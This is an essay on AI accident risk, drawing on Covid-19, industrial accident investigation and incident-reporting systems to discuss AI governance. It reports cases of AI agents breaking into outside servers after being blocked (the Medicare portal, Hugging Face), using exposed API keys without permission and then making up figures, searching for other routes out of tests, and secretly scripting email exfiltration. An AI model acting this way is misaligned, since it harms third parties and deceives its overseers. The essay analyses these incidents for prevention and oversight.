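Many people expect a slow AI takeoff to be safer than a sudden jump because it would leave time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. In the definition used by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, argued that Covid-19 had offered the same opportunities as a slow takeoff and that most institutions had wasted them.

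Governments had learned from SARS, but few applied the lessons to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most didn't use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people who wanted early action risked seeming to panic, while those who dismissed the virus as "just like the flu" seemed prudent. Krakovna expected similar arguments about AI. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved, but described her essay as fairly speculative.

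Some researchers replied that AI developers can decline to build or release a dangerous system, whereas nobody decides whether a new virus appears. They also expected to have years to make the important decisions, not the two months that most governments took in early 2020. Others thought AI's economic effects would be too obvious to dismiss.

The difference in the first reply is real. Stopping one company from releasing a system is much easier than stopping a virus, although stopping every capable company may not be. The argument about time is weaker. Governments had years of warnings about pandemics before 2020 and still bought too few masks. People can also see a technology's effects and still disagree about its dangers. As Krakovna said in the discussion, someone with a helpful household robot might take it as evidence that worries about more powerful AI are exaggerated.

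The pandemic is also evidence that institutions can act very quickly once they recognise a crisis. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating people that December. Developing a vaccine had usually taken many years. The speed depended partly on earlier research into other coronaviruses and into the technology behind some of the vaccines. Governments also paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked, but waited for the results before vaccinating the public. Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended separating the decision to manufacture a vaccine from the decision to use it.

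Governments also slowly got better at responding to new variants. In late 2020 they delayed again when the more contagious Alpha variant spread, and continued with plans to relax restrictions over Christmas. When Delta arrived the following spring, they postponed relaxing restrictions. In a later note on her essay, Krakovna cited faster responses to variants as a reason for some hope. Smaller AI disasters might likewise teach institutions to respond better, at least to dangers like those they have already seen.

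*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post written later in the pandemic, predicts a middling response to AI because that is how crises usually turn out. One commenter replied that if most ways of building powerful AI are fatal, the middling outcome might be human extinction. The post's reasoning from past crises is also limited, because people can only draw lessons from crises that humanity survived.

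Neither side can settle the question with Covid-19. A fast response is valuable when the first disaster is small enough to learn from, but less so when that disaster causes irreversible harm. Still, the pandemic gives us a reason not to assume that institutions are all competent or all incompetent. South Korea and the United States received similar warnings about the same virus, but South Korea had a usable test weeks earlier because it had prepared for the decision.

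### Triggers and review dates

Such preparation can include a trigger, a measurement that requires a particular action once it reaches a set level. The trigger has to come early enough to allow for delays. Suppose hospitals have 10,000 beds for epidemic patients, the number of patients doubles every four days, and restrictions take two weeks to slow the growth. Patient numbers will rise about elevenfold in that time (2^(14/4)), so restrictions must begin when only about 900 beds are full. With 91% of the beds still empty, a minister who has to argue for restrictions from scratch will seem to be overreacting. If her government agreed on the figure months earlier, she can point to the calculation instead.

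A badly chosen measurement will delay the trigger. In February 2020 British and American testing concentrated on travellers and their contacts, so the number of confirmed cases would have been a poor guide to local spread. Testing a sample of hospital patients with pneumonia, regardless of where they had been, could have shown whether the virus was spreading. A trigger should also leave ministers free to act sooner if they see a danger it does not cover.

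Restrictions need a review date, but an automatic end date can cause trouble. In October 2020 Northern Ireland introduced restrictions for four weeks, although advisers had recommended six. Ministers later extended them for a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two weeks. Hallett associates the lapse with a 25% rise in cases, though such a short period proves little about the cause. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that by 2021 all four UK governments planned to lift restrictions based on data instead of fixed dates.

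The date should therefore require a decision without determining the outcome. For example, a government might have to publish the latest evidence every 28 days and ask parliament to renew, change or end the restrictions. The inquiry recommended time limits and regular reporting for emergency powers, which would help prevent restrictions from continuing out of habit. Ministers could still ignore an inconvenient trigger, as Welsh ministers put off acting on advice in October 2020. If they had to explain the delay publicly within a day or two, it would at least be harder to hide.

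A government could set a similar trigger for AI. For example, if an AI agent broke into an outside organisation's systems without permission, developers would have to cut off similar agents' internet access for 14 days while independent investigators looked for the cause. On the last day, officials would have to lift, narrow or renew the restriction and publish their reasons. Unlike a company's own stop rule, the restriction would apply to competitors too, so a company would lose less by obeying it. But it would interrupt useful work at companies that had done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to keep it short and limit it to agents with similar abilities.

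The triggers would need frequent review. If some measure of what AI agents can do doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, and a rule that officials checked annually could soon be out of date. A government would also need to learn about the break-in promptly. In an epidemic, hospital staff can see beds filling up, but an AI company may be the only one that knows what its agents have done.

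## Investigating failures and reporting them

The people closest to a failure usually know the most about it and have the most to lose by describing it. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a wrong setting has a good reason to correct it without reporting it. If a confusing screen led to the error, her colleagues keep using that screen, and one of them may make the same error when the consequences are more serious.

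A change in Danish law suggests that fear of punishment can suppress many error reports. In 2001 Denmark let air traffic controllers report their errors in confidence and without penalty, except in cases such as gross negligence. Their employer received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, which may explain part of the rise. But a duty to report is hard to enforce when only the controller knows about the error, so the protection probably mattered a great deal.

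Blame can also end an investigation too early. Dekker (2017) contrasts an old view, in which investigators stop once they find human error, with a newer one, in which they go on to ask how people's tools, tasks and workplace led to it. The two international reports on Chernobyl differed in roughly this way. Reason (1997) suggests that managers still settle for blame because writing another procedure or retraining the culprit shows that they are doing something, which relieves anxiety even though it may not prevent the next accident.

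### Investigating a deleted database

Suppose a company that takes bookings for dental clinics uses an AI agent to merge duplicate patient records. The company has promised the clinics a new app on Monday. On Friday afternoon the agent stops because it lacks permission to change the live database. The company's permission review takes two working days, so an engineer gives the agent an administrator role, which takes her a minute. She means to withdraw the role that evening but forgets. On Saturday night the agent deletes 40,000 records as duplicates. Many belong to different patients in the same family who share an address and phone number.

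An investigation that stops at the engineer's mistakes is quick. She broke the access policy and forgot to withdraw the role, so she gets a warning and her colleagues take a training course. These findings are true, but the next engineer with a Monday deadline will face the same two-day wait.

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who investigated the Therac-25, developed a different approach called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a problem of control, with people, software, managers and regulators all acting as controllers. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and has some model of what is happening. An accident occurs when their commands fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller's model is wrong. This can happen without any part breaking, as when the dental company's agent used a permission it really had.

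CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents in this way. The analyst first states the limit that should have held. In this case, the agent must never delete a record the company can't restore. The analyst then maps the controllers, meaning the people and systems that were supposed to enforce that limit, and asks what each one did and why. Finally, the analyst looks for problems that affect several controllers, such as poor communication or a gradual change in working habits.

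| Controller | What happened | Why | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | It deleted records of different people | Its instructions treated a shared address and phone number as proof of a duplicate | Let it mark records for deletion, with a delay |
| Engineer | She gave it too much access and forgot to withdraw it | The proper review would have missed the deadline | Make emergency roles expire after two hours |
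| Security team | They didn't notice the new role | They received a list of changes only on Wednesdays | Send an immediate alert |
| Weekend supervisor | He let the job continue | His screen showed "duplicates resolved", not deletions | Show deletions and pause after 500 |
| Managers | They kept a slow review alongside urgent deadlines | Nobody had told them how often engineers bypassed it | Offer a same-day review and count the bypasses |

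Suppose the analyst also finds that engineers bypassed the review for 31 of the last 40 urgent changes, and forgot to withdraw the role in nine of those cases. Warning one engineer would do little to prevent either problem, but if the role expired automatically, nobody would have to remember to withdraw it.

*Balancing Accountability and Learning*, a chapter in a textbook on human error, describes each factor behind an accident as necessary, but sufficient only in combination with the others. If so, the company doesn't have to decide which was the "real" cause and can start with the changes that are cheapest and most reliable. It should still check that each factor made a difference. For example, even if the security team was short of staff that weekend, this wouldn't have mattered, because the list wasn't due until Wednesday.

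CAST takes longer than blaming the engineer, and its results depend on where the analyst stops, since she could go on to examine the clinics, the agent's developer and the privacy regulator. There is also little evidence that organisations using CAST have fewer accidents than those using other careful methods. The choice of method may matter less than how far the investigator is willing to look. In 2014 Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson applied STAMP and two other methods to a British train derailment, and concluded that one of the other two, based on Reason's Swiss cheese model, could also cover the wider system.

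### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can bear the legal and moral blame despite having had limited control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had cut the flow of water. But the pipe that maintenance workers were trying to unclog that night had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to repair it. Managers had also directed staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The President's Commission described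 such problems at length but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

When Elish wrote, the operator in the Uber crash was facing possible charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber, which settled with Elaine Herzberg's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. "Limited control" only partly describes her position, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking and removed the second operator, and no one at the company faced charges for those decisions.

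An investigator cannot learn from the concept how much control is too little to justify blame. She could ask whether a reasonably careful person in the same role, with the same information and time, would have prevented the harm. The operators at Three Mile Island have a better defence on this test than an operator who was looking at a phone.

### Amazon's and Meta's explanations

When an AI agent's change interrupted an AWS service in December 2025, Amazon called the cause "user error, not AI error". That label may be accurate about the permission, but it doesn't explain why the engineer's role was too broad or why the agent could use that role without a second person's approval. According to TechRadar, one of the Financial Times' sources called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, so a CAST analysis would have to include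 the managers who set that target.

Amazon can reasonably reply that calling the cause an "AI error" might have drawn attention away from the permission, which was too broad for anyone. Its remedy, compulsory peer review, also went further than correcting the engineer, and Amazon says it reviews every incident, however small, for lessons. But Amazon sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the label it chose, and it has not published its internal report.

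Amazon gave a more useful explanation of one of its retail outages in March 2026. It said that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon still called this a user error, but a reader can see that the wiki, the tool and the limits on damage all needed attention.

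In its comment on its 2026 data exposure, Meta likewise pointed to the engineer who had followed an agent's wrong answer without further checks. Futurism described this as shifting the blame to human error. We expect engineers to check advice before changing who can see sensitive data, but Meta did not explain in its comment why one person's change could expose so much of it for almost two hours.

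Blaming the AI can be just as unhelpful. Headlines about a "rogue" agent suggest that nobody could have prevented the damage, although people gave the agent its access and chose not to limit it. An agent also can't compensate the people it harms.

### Accountability and just culture

Many people reasonably worry that careless people will escape punishment if investigators always look for causes beyond the individual. Two American doctors, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, made this argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They accepted that bad systems cause most medical errors, but pointed out that some doctors kept failing to wash their hands even where hospitals had made it easy and explained why it mattered. They proposed penalties for repeated failures, such as a week's suspension from treating patients.

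Reason's proposed line between blameless and blameworthy acts is the basis of what he called a just culture. Its supporters agree that some acts deserve punishment. In one common test, called substitution, investigators consider whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances. At the dental company, colleagues did so in 31 of 40 cases, so the company should fix the review before it punishes anyone. If the engineer had switched off an alert to hide what she had done, discipline would be appropriate.

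The substitution test can excuse too much. If everyone on a ward has stopped washing their hands, each doctor passes the test, although patients still catch infections. The hospital should then announce that the rule now matters, remove any obstacles to following it, and enforce it from that date.

Dekker, who replied to Wachter and Pronovost in the same journal and wrote *Just Culture*, is more concerned with who decides which acts deserve blame. A manager who set an impossible deadline has an interest in finding the engineer reckless. It would be fairer to use a panel that includes people who do the same job and excludes anyone whose own decisions are in question. Dekker also holds that people can be accountable by giving a full account of what they did, without necessarily being punished.

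That may satisfy a patient who wants to know what happened, but it is a weak response to leaders who ignored repeated warnings. The case for holding them personally accountable is stronger than it is for most operators, because they had more time, information and power to change the system. A just culture should therefore apply the same tests to managers.

### Reporting in aviation and nuclear power

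In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. Through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names from reports, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

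NASA has received more than two million reports, so people evidently trust the system. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but improvements in aircraft, training and air traffic control could also explain that. Cases in which a report led someone to correct a confusing chart or runway sign are better evidence than the overall trend.

The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot fine anyone or write regulations. This lets it criticise regulators as well as companies. Federal law bars parties to a damages suit from using its reports as evidence, which encourages witnesses to be frank. The transport secretary must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. By the board's count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations, though this does not show how many lives the changes saved. The board also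 names a probable cause, which can focus most of the attention on one person, as in the Uber crash.

The nuclear industry had also failed to share a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut the emergency water because a tank looked full. The reactor was at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no such warning reached Three Mile Island before operators there made the same mistake.

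In December 1979 American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants and share lessons. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies, and grades each plant confidentially. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies have a strong reason to cooperate because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

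The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and plants improved their control rooms and training. A drawback of INPO's confidentiality is that outsiders can't check its grades. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the Commission had caught the problem in time.

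### What exists for AI

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB with a legal right to investigate any company's failures. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms from press and public reports, and its entry numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Recent entries include an AI note-taker that falsely recorded a patient's use of psychedelic mushrooms, and a police officer who used a licence-plate system to track a woman. These entries give researchers useful leads, but a journalist or victim has to learn of an event before it can appear in the database.

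The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news stories. Its entry on the AWS outage, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), calls the tool's actions central and refers to at least two outages. Amazon denies that the second affected AWS. The OECD attaches a notice that such entries do not represent its official views.

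OpenAI began its own reporting scheme after criticism for not disclosing an incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended. In one case, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, which give programs access to online services, and used them without permission. When this failed, it made up the figures.

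Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Some flexibility is reasonable because complex cases take longer to understand and early publication might reveal a flaw that others could exploit. But these may also be the cases in which outsiders most need a report, and OpenAI's own staff decide what to publish.

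The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises anonymous channels and no retaliation for reports made in good faith. An industry-wide confidential scheme would be harder to set up than NASA's. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, while only a few companies train the most capable models, so removing names from a report might not hide where it came from.

Some laws also require AI developers to report incidents. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of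 death or serious injury. A New York law with a 72-hour deadline takes effect in January 2027.

These laws mainly concern severe harm. California's definition, for example, covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. It would probably not cover an agent that breaks into a government website and copies harmless statistics, even if the same behaviour could do great damage elsewhere. Aviation regulators want to hear about near misses because a failure that does no harm once may do great damage the next time.

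### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it research public spending on medicines. The agent tried a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without a password. It read non-public files, including aggregate statistics and file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

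Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* shows how slowly news of the breach reached the government and the public, drawing on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw and took the site offline on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach on 19 September, and he announced it on the 24th.

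For about eight of the twelve weeks before its email, OpenAI had not recorded the breach, so better monitoring would have saved the most time. OpenAI attributed the remaining four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a good reason to delay a public report, but not to delay warning the owner of the server. The flaw remained open during those weeks, and someone with worse intentions could have found it. If an early warning had turned out to be wrong, Services Australia would have lost a few hours of staff time.

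The government also handled the incident imperfectly. Its agencies had not detected the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Her department's head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. Victims of a breach can therefore want secrecy too, at least until they have fixed the flaw.

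Albanese said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prosecution might deter carelessness, but it might also discourage other companies from looking for breaches, which is how OpenAI found this one. As a compromise modelled on NASA's ten-day limit, a government could offer leniency for unintended breaches only to companies that warn the victim within, say, 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a breach, a rule that would have excluded OpenAI.

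### Why incident counts are not error rates

Reports can increase because a system is becoming more dangerous or because people are reporting a larger share of incidents. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 unauthorised actions one year and staff report 10% of them. The next year the company improves both its agents and its reporting, so the agents take 500 unauthorised actions and staff report 40%. Reports double from 100 to 200 while the number of unauthorised actions halves. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better leadership and teamwork recorded more medication errors, probably because nurses there were more willing to report them.

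Analysts also have to choose what counts as one incident. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* puts all the break-ins from Anthropic's misconfigured tests into one entry. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, so an analyst could count one, three or six. Dates are also a problem, because a database can add a case years after it was first reported. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case involving a Kansas police lieutenant that a local television station had reported in 2022.

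Even a complete count of incidents would need a denominator, such as the number of tasks the agents performed, to show how often failures happen. OpenAI says its six reports don't indicate how often its models misbehave, and NASA gives a similar warning about its voluntary reports from pilots. Incident reports are better for learning that a failure is possible and how it happened, since a single well-investigated case can show both.

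A company could estimate the rate of unauthorised actions by having people examine a random sample of past runs. If they found 12 in 10,000 runs, the rate would be about 0.12%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.06% to 0.21%. The company could plant errors in the sample to see how many the reviewers tend to miss. As with Anthropic's tests, it would also need separate rates for agents with different kinds of access.

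## How far past accidents are a guide to AI

Accident research also lacks comparable records of operations that ended safely. Investigators spent months reconstructing the night before the *Challenger* launch, but successful launches don't get such inquiries. Past disasters therefore show how an error can lead to an accident much better than they show how often errors do.

Suppose 10,000 companies run hazardous plants, and 6,000 of them skip safety checks to meet deadlines. In one year ten companies have a serious accident, and nine of those ten skip checks. Someone who studies only the accidents will find skipped checks in 90% of them. But 5,991 of the 6,000 companies that skipped checks had no accident that year. Skipping checks still matters, because it made an accident six times as likely (9 in 6,000 compared with 1 in 4,000), and a company that skips checks for 40 years has about a 6%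 chance of an accident in that time. An investigator can calculate these figures only by also counting the companies that had no accident.

The record also leaves out the worst possible accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, so nobody could learn from one such disaster how to prevent another. The lack of such a disaster so far is only weak evidence that new technologies won't cause one.

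### Airline safety

Aviation has had some of the most closely studied disasters, yet flying is very safe. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

One year's death toll is weak evidence of a trend. In 2025, 394 people died on board, about twice the five-year average, but two crashes accounted for 77% of the deaths. If the average is six fatal accidents a year, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in four.

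The figures also suggest that accident rates depend heavily on how people run the system. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights, nearly 40 times the rate for North Asian airlines. The accident counts are small, and runways and weather differ between the regions, but training, maintenance and government oversight differ too.

Aviation is good evidence that people can make a dangerous technology much safer. But doing so took many decades, thousands of accidents, and investigators with the power to find out what had happened. Even now, according to IATA, governments completed only 63% of accident investigations from 2019 to 2023 in line with international rules.

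### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, even well-managed ones, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to contradict his view. These included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant.

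On an aircraft carrier, a young and constantly changing crew lands jets on a moving deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The ship has a strict hierarchy, but a junior sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck can stop the landings. Perrow had argued that an organisation can't be centralised and decentralised at once. The Berkeley researchers replied that people who have all trained in the same goals and habits can decide separately and still act consistently.

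In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five practices of these "high-reliability organisations". Staff study small failures closely, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They seek more than one explanation for an odd event. Some staff always keep track of the whole operation. They practise improvising. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank.

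This research also has a selection problem. Roberts identified such organisations partly by how often they could have had a catastrophe and didn't. Researchers who study only successes can't tell whether the practices prevented accidents, because organisations that had accidents may have followed the same practices.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever accidentally caused a nuclear explosion, and he had expected the high-reliability theory to do better, but he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, set off the sabotage alarm after seeing a figure (probably a bear) climbing the fence. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters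 to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan also found that a safeguard can create a new danger. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland, which it had been circling as a backup to the base's early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew was supposed to report whether there had been an attack. If the bomber had crashed into the base, commanders could have lost contact with both at once and might have mistaken this for the start of a war.

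Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. A supporter of the opposing theory could answer that people or safeguards stopped every one of these errors, as they should in a reliable organisation. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't show which theory is right, because that record is compatible with a yearly chance of one of up to about 4%.

Part of the disagreement comes from leaving out the timescale. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that an inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if it would take longer to happen than the system will last. Suppose a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Its operators will probably never see one, but an industry with 400 such reactors should expect one about every 25 years. So a manager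 could be right that her plant is safe even though Perrow is also right about the industry.

An organisation can also lose its reliability through what Scott Snook called practical drift, in which people slowly adapt their local work away from the written procedure. This does little harm while there is slack. In an emergency, each team relies on the others to follow the procedure exactly, but by then they may all have stopped following it.

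### High reliability for AI

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied this research to AI in *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019). One of his examples is the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with an automated defence system. In 1988 its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy then overhauled its training and adopted many high-reliability practices.

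Dietterich argued that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events. It correctly identified 234 people wanted for arrest and gave 2,451 false alarms. Officers at an event might handle the false alarms by checking each match before approaching anyone, but an officer has no time to check when her body camera identifies the man in front of her as armed and wanted.

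Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch for complacency or overconfidence among the staff, and to be able to halt operations. This could help with a tired night shift, but the monitoring system would need checking too, and it might share a fault with the system the staff are supervising. He suggested combining several different models to reduce that risk.

AI companies may find some of these practices hard to copy. A carrier's crew can study the failures of equipment that will be in service for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, and what its staff learned about the old model may not apply to the new one. Other practices, such as letting anyone stop a test or reporting every anomaly, depend less on knowing a particular model.

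### Two uses of the same history

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *Organizational Risks*, treat failures inside AI organisations as one of four routes to catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape human control. They argue that accidents happen even without competitors, citing *Challenger*, Chernobyl and a 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. They say AI could be worse because its developers understand it less well than engineers understand reactors. Since not every accident can be prevented, they argue that organisations should concentrate on stopping accidents from turning into catastrophes.

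Their examples support the claim that accidents don't require a rival, but rivals are only one source of pressure to rush. Kroll and colleagues write that the Chernobyl test ran late into the night partly so that nearby factories could meet their quarterly production quotas. An agreement to end the race between AI companies would therefore leave many ordinary reasons for rushing in place.

Kroll and colleagues use much of the same history to argue for a different priority. They study systems that organisations already use. They reject questions about risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future inventions, because they think such questions distract from how people, machines and incentives combine to do harm. In one of their examples, an American healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients had spent less on care for the same conditions,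 the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not realise that using past costs would cause it.

Researchers can check this approach's claims against real patients and real decisions. It is also a useful corrective for companies that treat a model's good test scores as proof that a whole hospital or bank will use it safely. But Kroll and colleagues themselves say that organisations underestimate risk partly because they imagine too few of the things a system could do, which is a reason to consider harms with no precedent. A group of AI agents breaking into another company on their own initiative was hypothetical in 2023 but had happened by July 2026.

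The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite show that capable organisations make serious errors, but none of those errors came close to ending civilisation. To conclude that an AI accident could end civilisation, they also need an argument about how AI differs from a reactor or a shuttle.

### How AI differs from earlier automation

AI agents can act faster than the people watching them, as happened at PocketOS. Knight Capital's trading program was fast too, but agents work that fast on tasks that used to need a person's judgement, such as deciding which records to delete. Their speed mostly makes errors more dangerous, although an automatic monitor can pause an agent faster than a person could.

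Developers can run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies are so similar that the same input can mislead many of them at once. Airline crews differ more in experience and mood, so something that confuses one crew may not confuse another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that copying also makes a leak hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded. However, a company can correct every copy it controls within a day, while retraining 10,000 pilots takes years.

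Airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year in aircraft whose designs change slowly, but an AI agent released last month has no comparable operating record. Past accident rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for AI agents. Developers can partly make up for the lack of experience by running a million test tasks before release, but a model may behave differently in real use if it can distinguish the tests from the real thing.

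Past accidents are a weaker guide to AI mainly because an agent can pursue its task in ways nobody told it to. After staff closed their first route to the internet, OpenAI's agents looked for others, which a faulty part such as the relief valve that stuck open and let water out at Three Mile Island cannot do. Engineers often estimate a safeguard's reliability as if faults occurred at random. If one of 1,000 possible routes out of a test is open, a random fault has a 0.1% chance of hitting it, but an agent that tries 700 different routes has a 70% chance of finding it.

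### Operator error and misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The break-in was possible only because OpenAI both resumed the tests and had agents that departed from their task.

Comparing models under the same human error helps to separate the effect of the error from the effect of the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company, while a newer model stopped. Human error left the connection open in both cases, so the difference in what happened next came largely from the models. The comparison covers only a few runs, but it suggests that better-behaved models can make some operator errors less harmful.

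The distinction is harder to draw when people cause the misalignment by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers, while tidying up code, reversed the sign of the reward meant to make a model's answers helpful and uplifting. Training then favoured whatever people had rated worst, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The researchers had made a slip, like pulling the wrong lever, but it produced a model with the wrong aims.

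In a more recent case, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thought this might have come from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the text an agent reads. If so, a sensible safety measure contributed to the behaviour, and it is hard to say whether anyone made an error.

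A forecast about operator error therefore depends on who counts as an operator. Operator error includes much of what others call misalignment if the researchers who train a model count as operators, but it excludes the reversed reward if only the people who configure, supervise or stop the agent do. Asking which change would have stopped the harm is more useful for prevention, and several changes would have stopped it at Hugging Face.

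### When an ordinary error could become a catastrophe

Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm to roughly 10% of the world's population from which humanity could still recover. No industrial accident has come close. To come close, an ordinary operator error would probably have to reach many people or systems, cause irreversible harm, involve a fault that also disables the backups, and leave no time to intervene. Past accidents have met some of these conditions.

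| Case | Wide reach | Irreversible harm | Shared fault | No time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Much of Europe | Yes | Other reactors had the same flaw | Yes, once the power surged |
| Knight Capital | Mainly one firm | Mostly | Yes, after the failed repair | Too little in practice |
| CrowdStrike | Worldwide | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Mainly two companies | Partly | Yes, among the agents | No, it took days |

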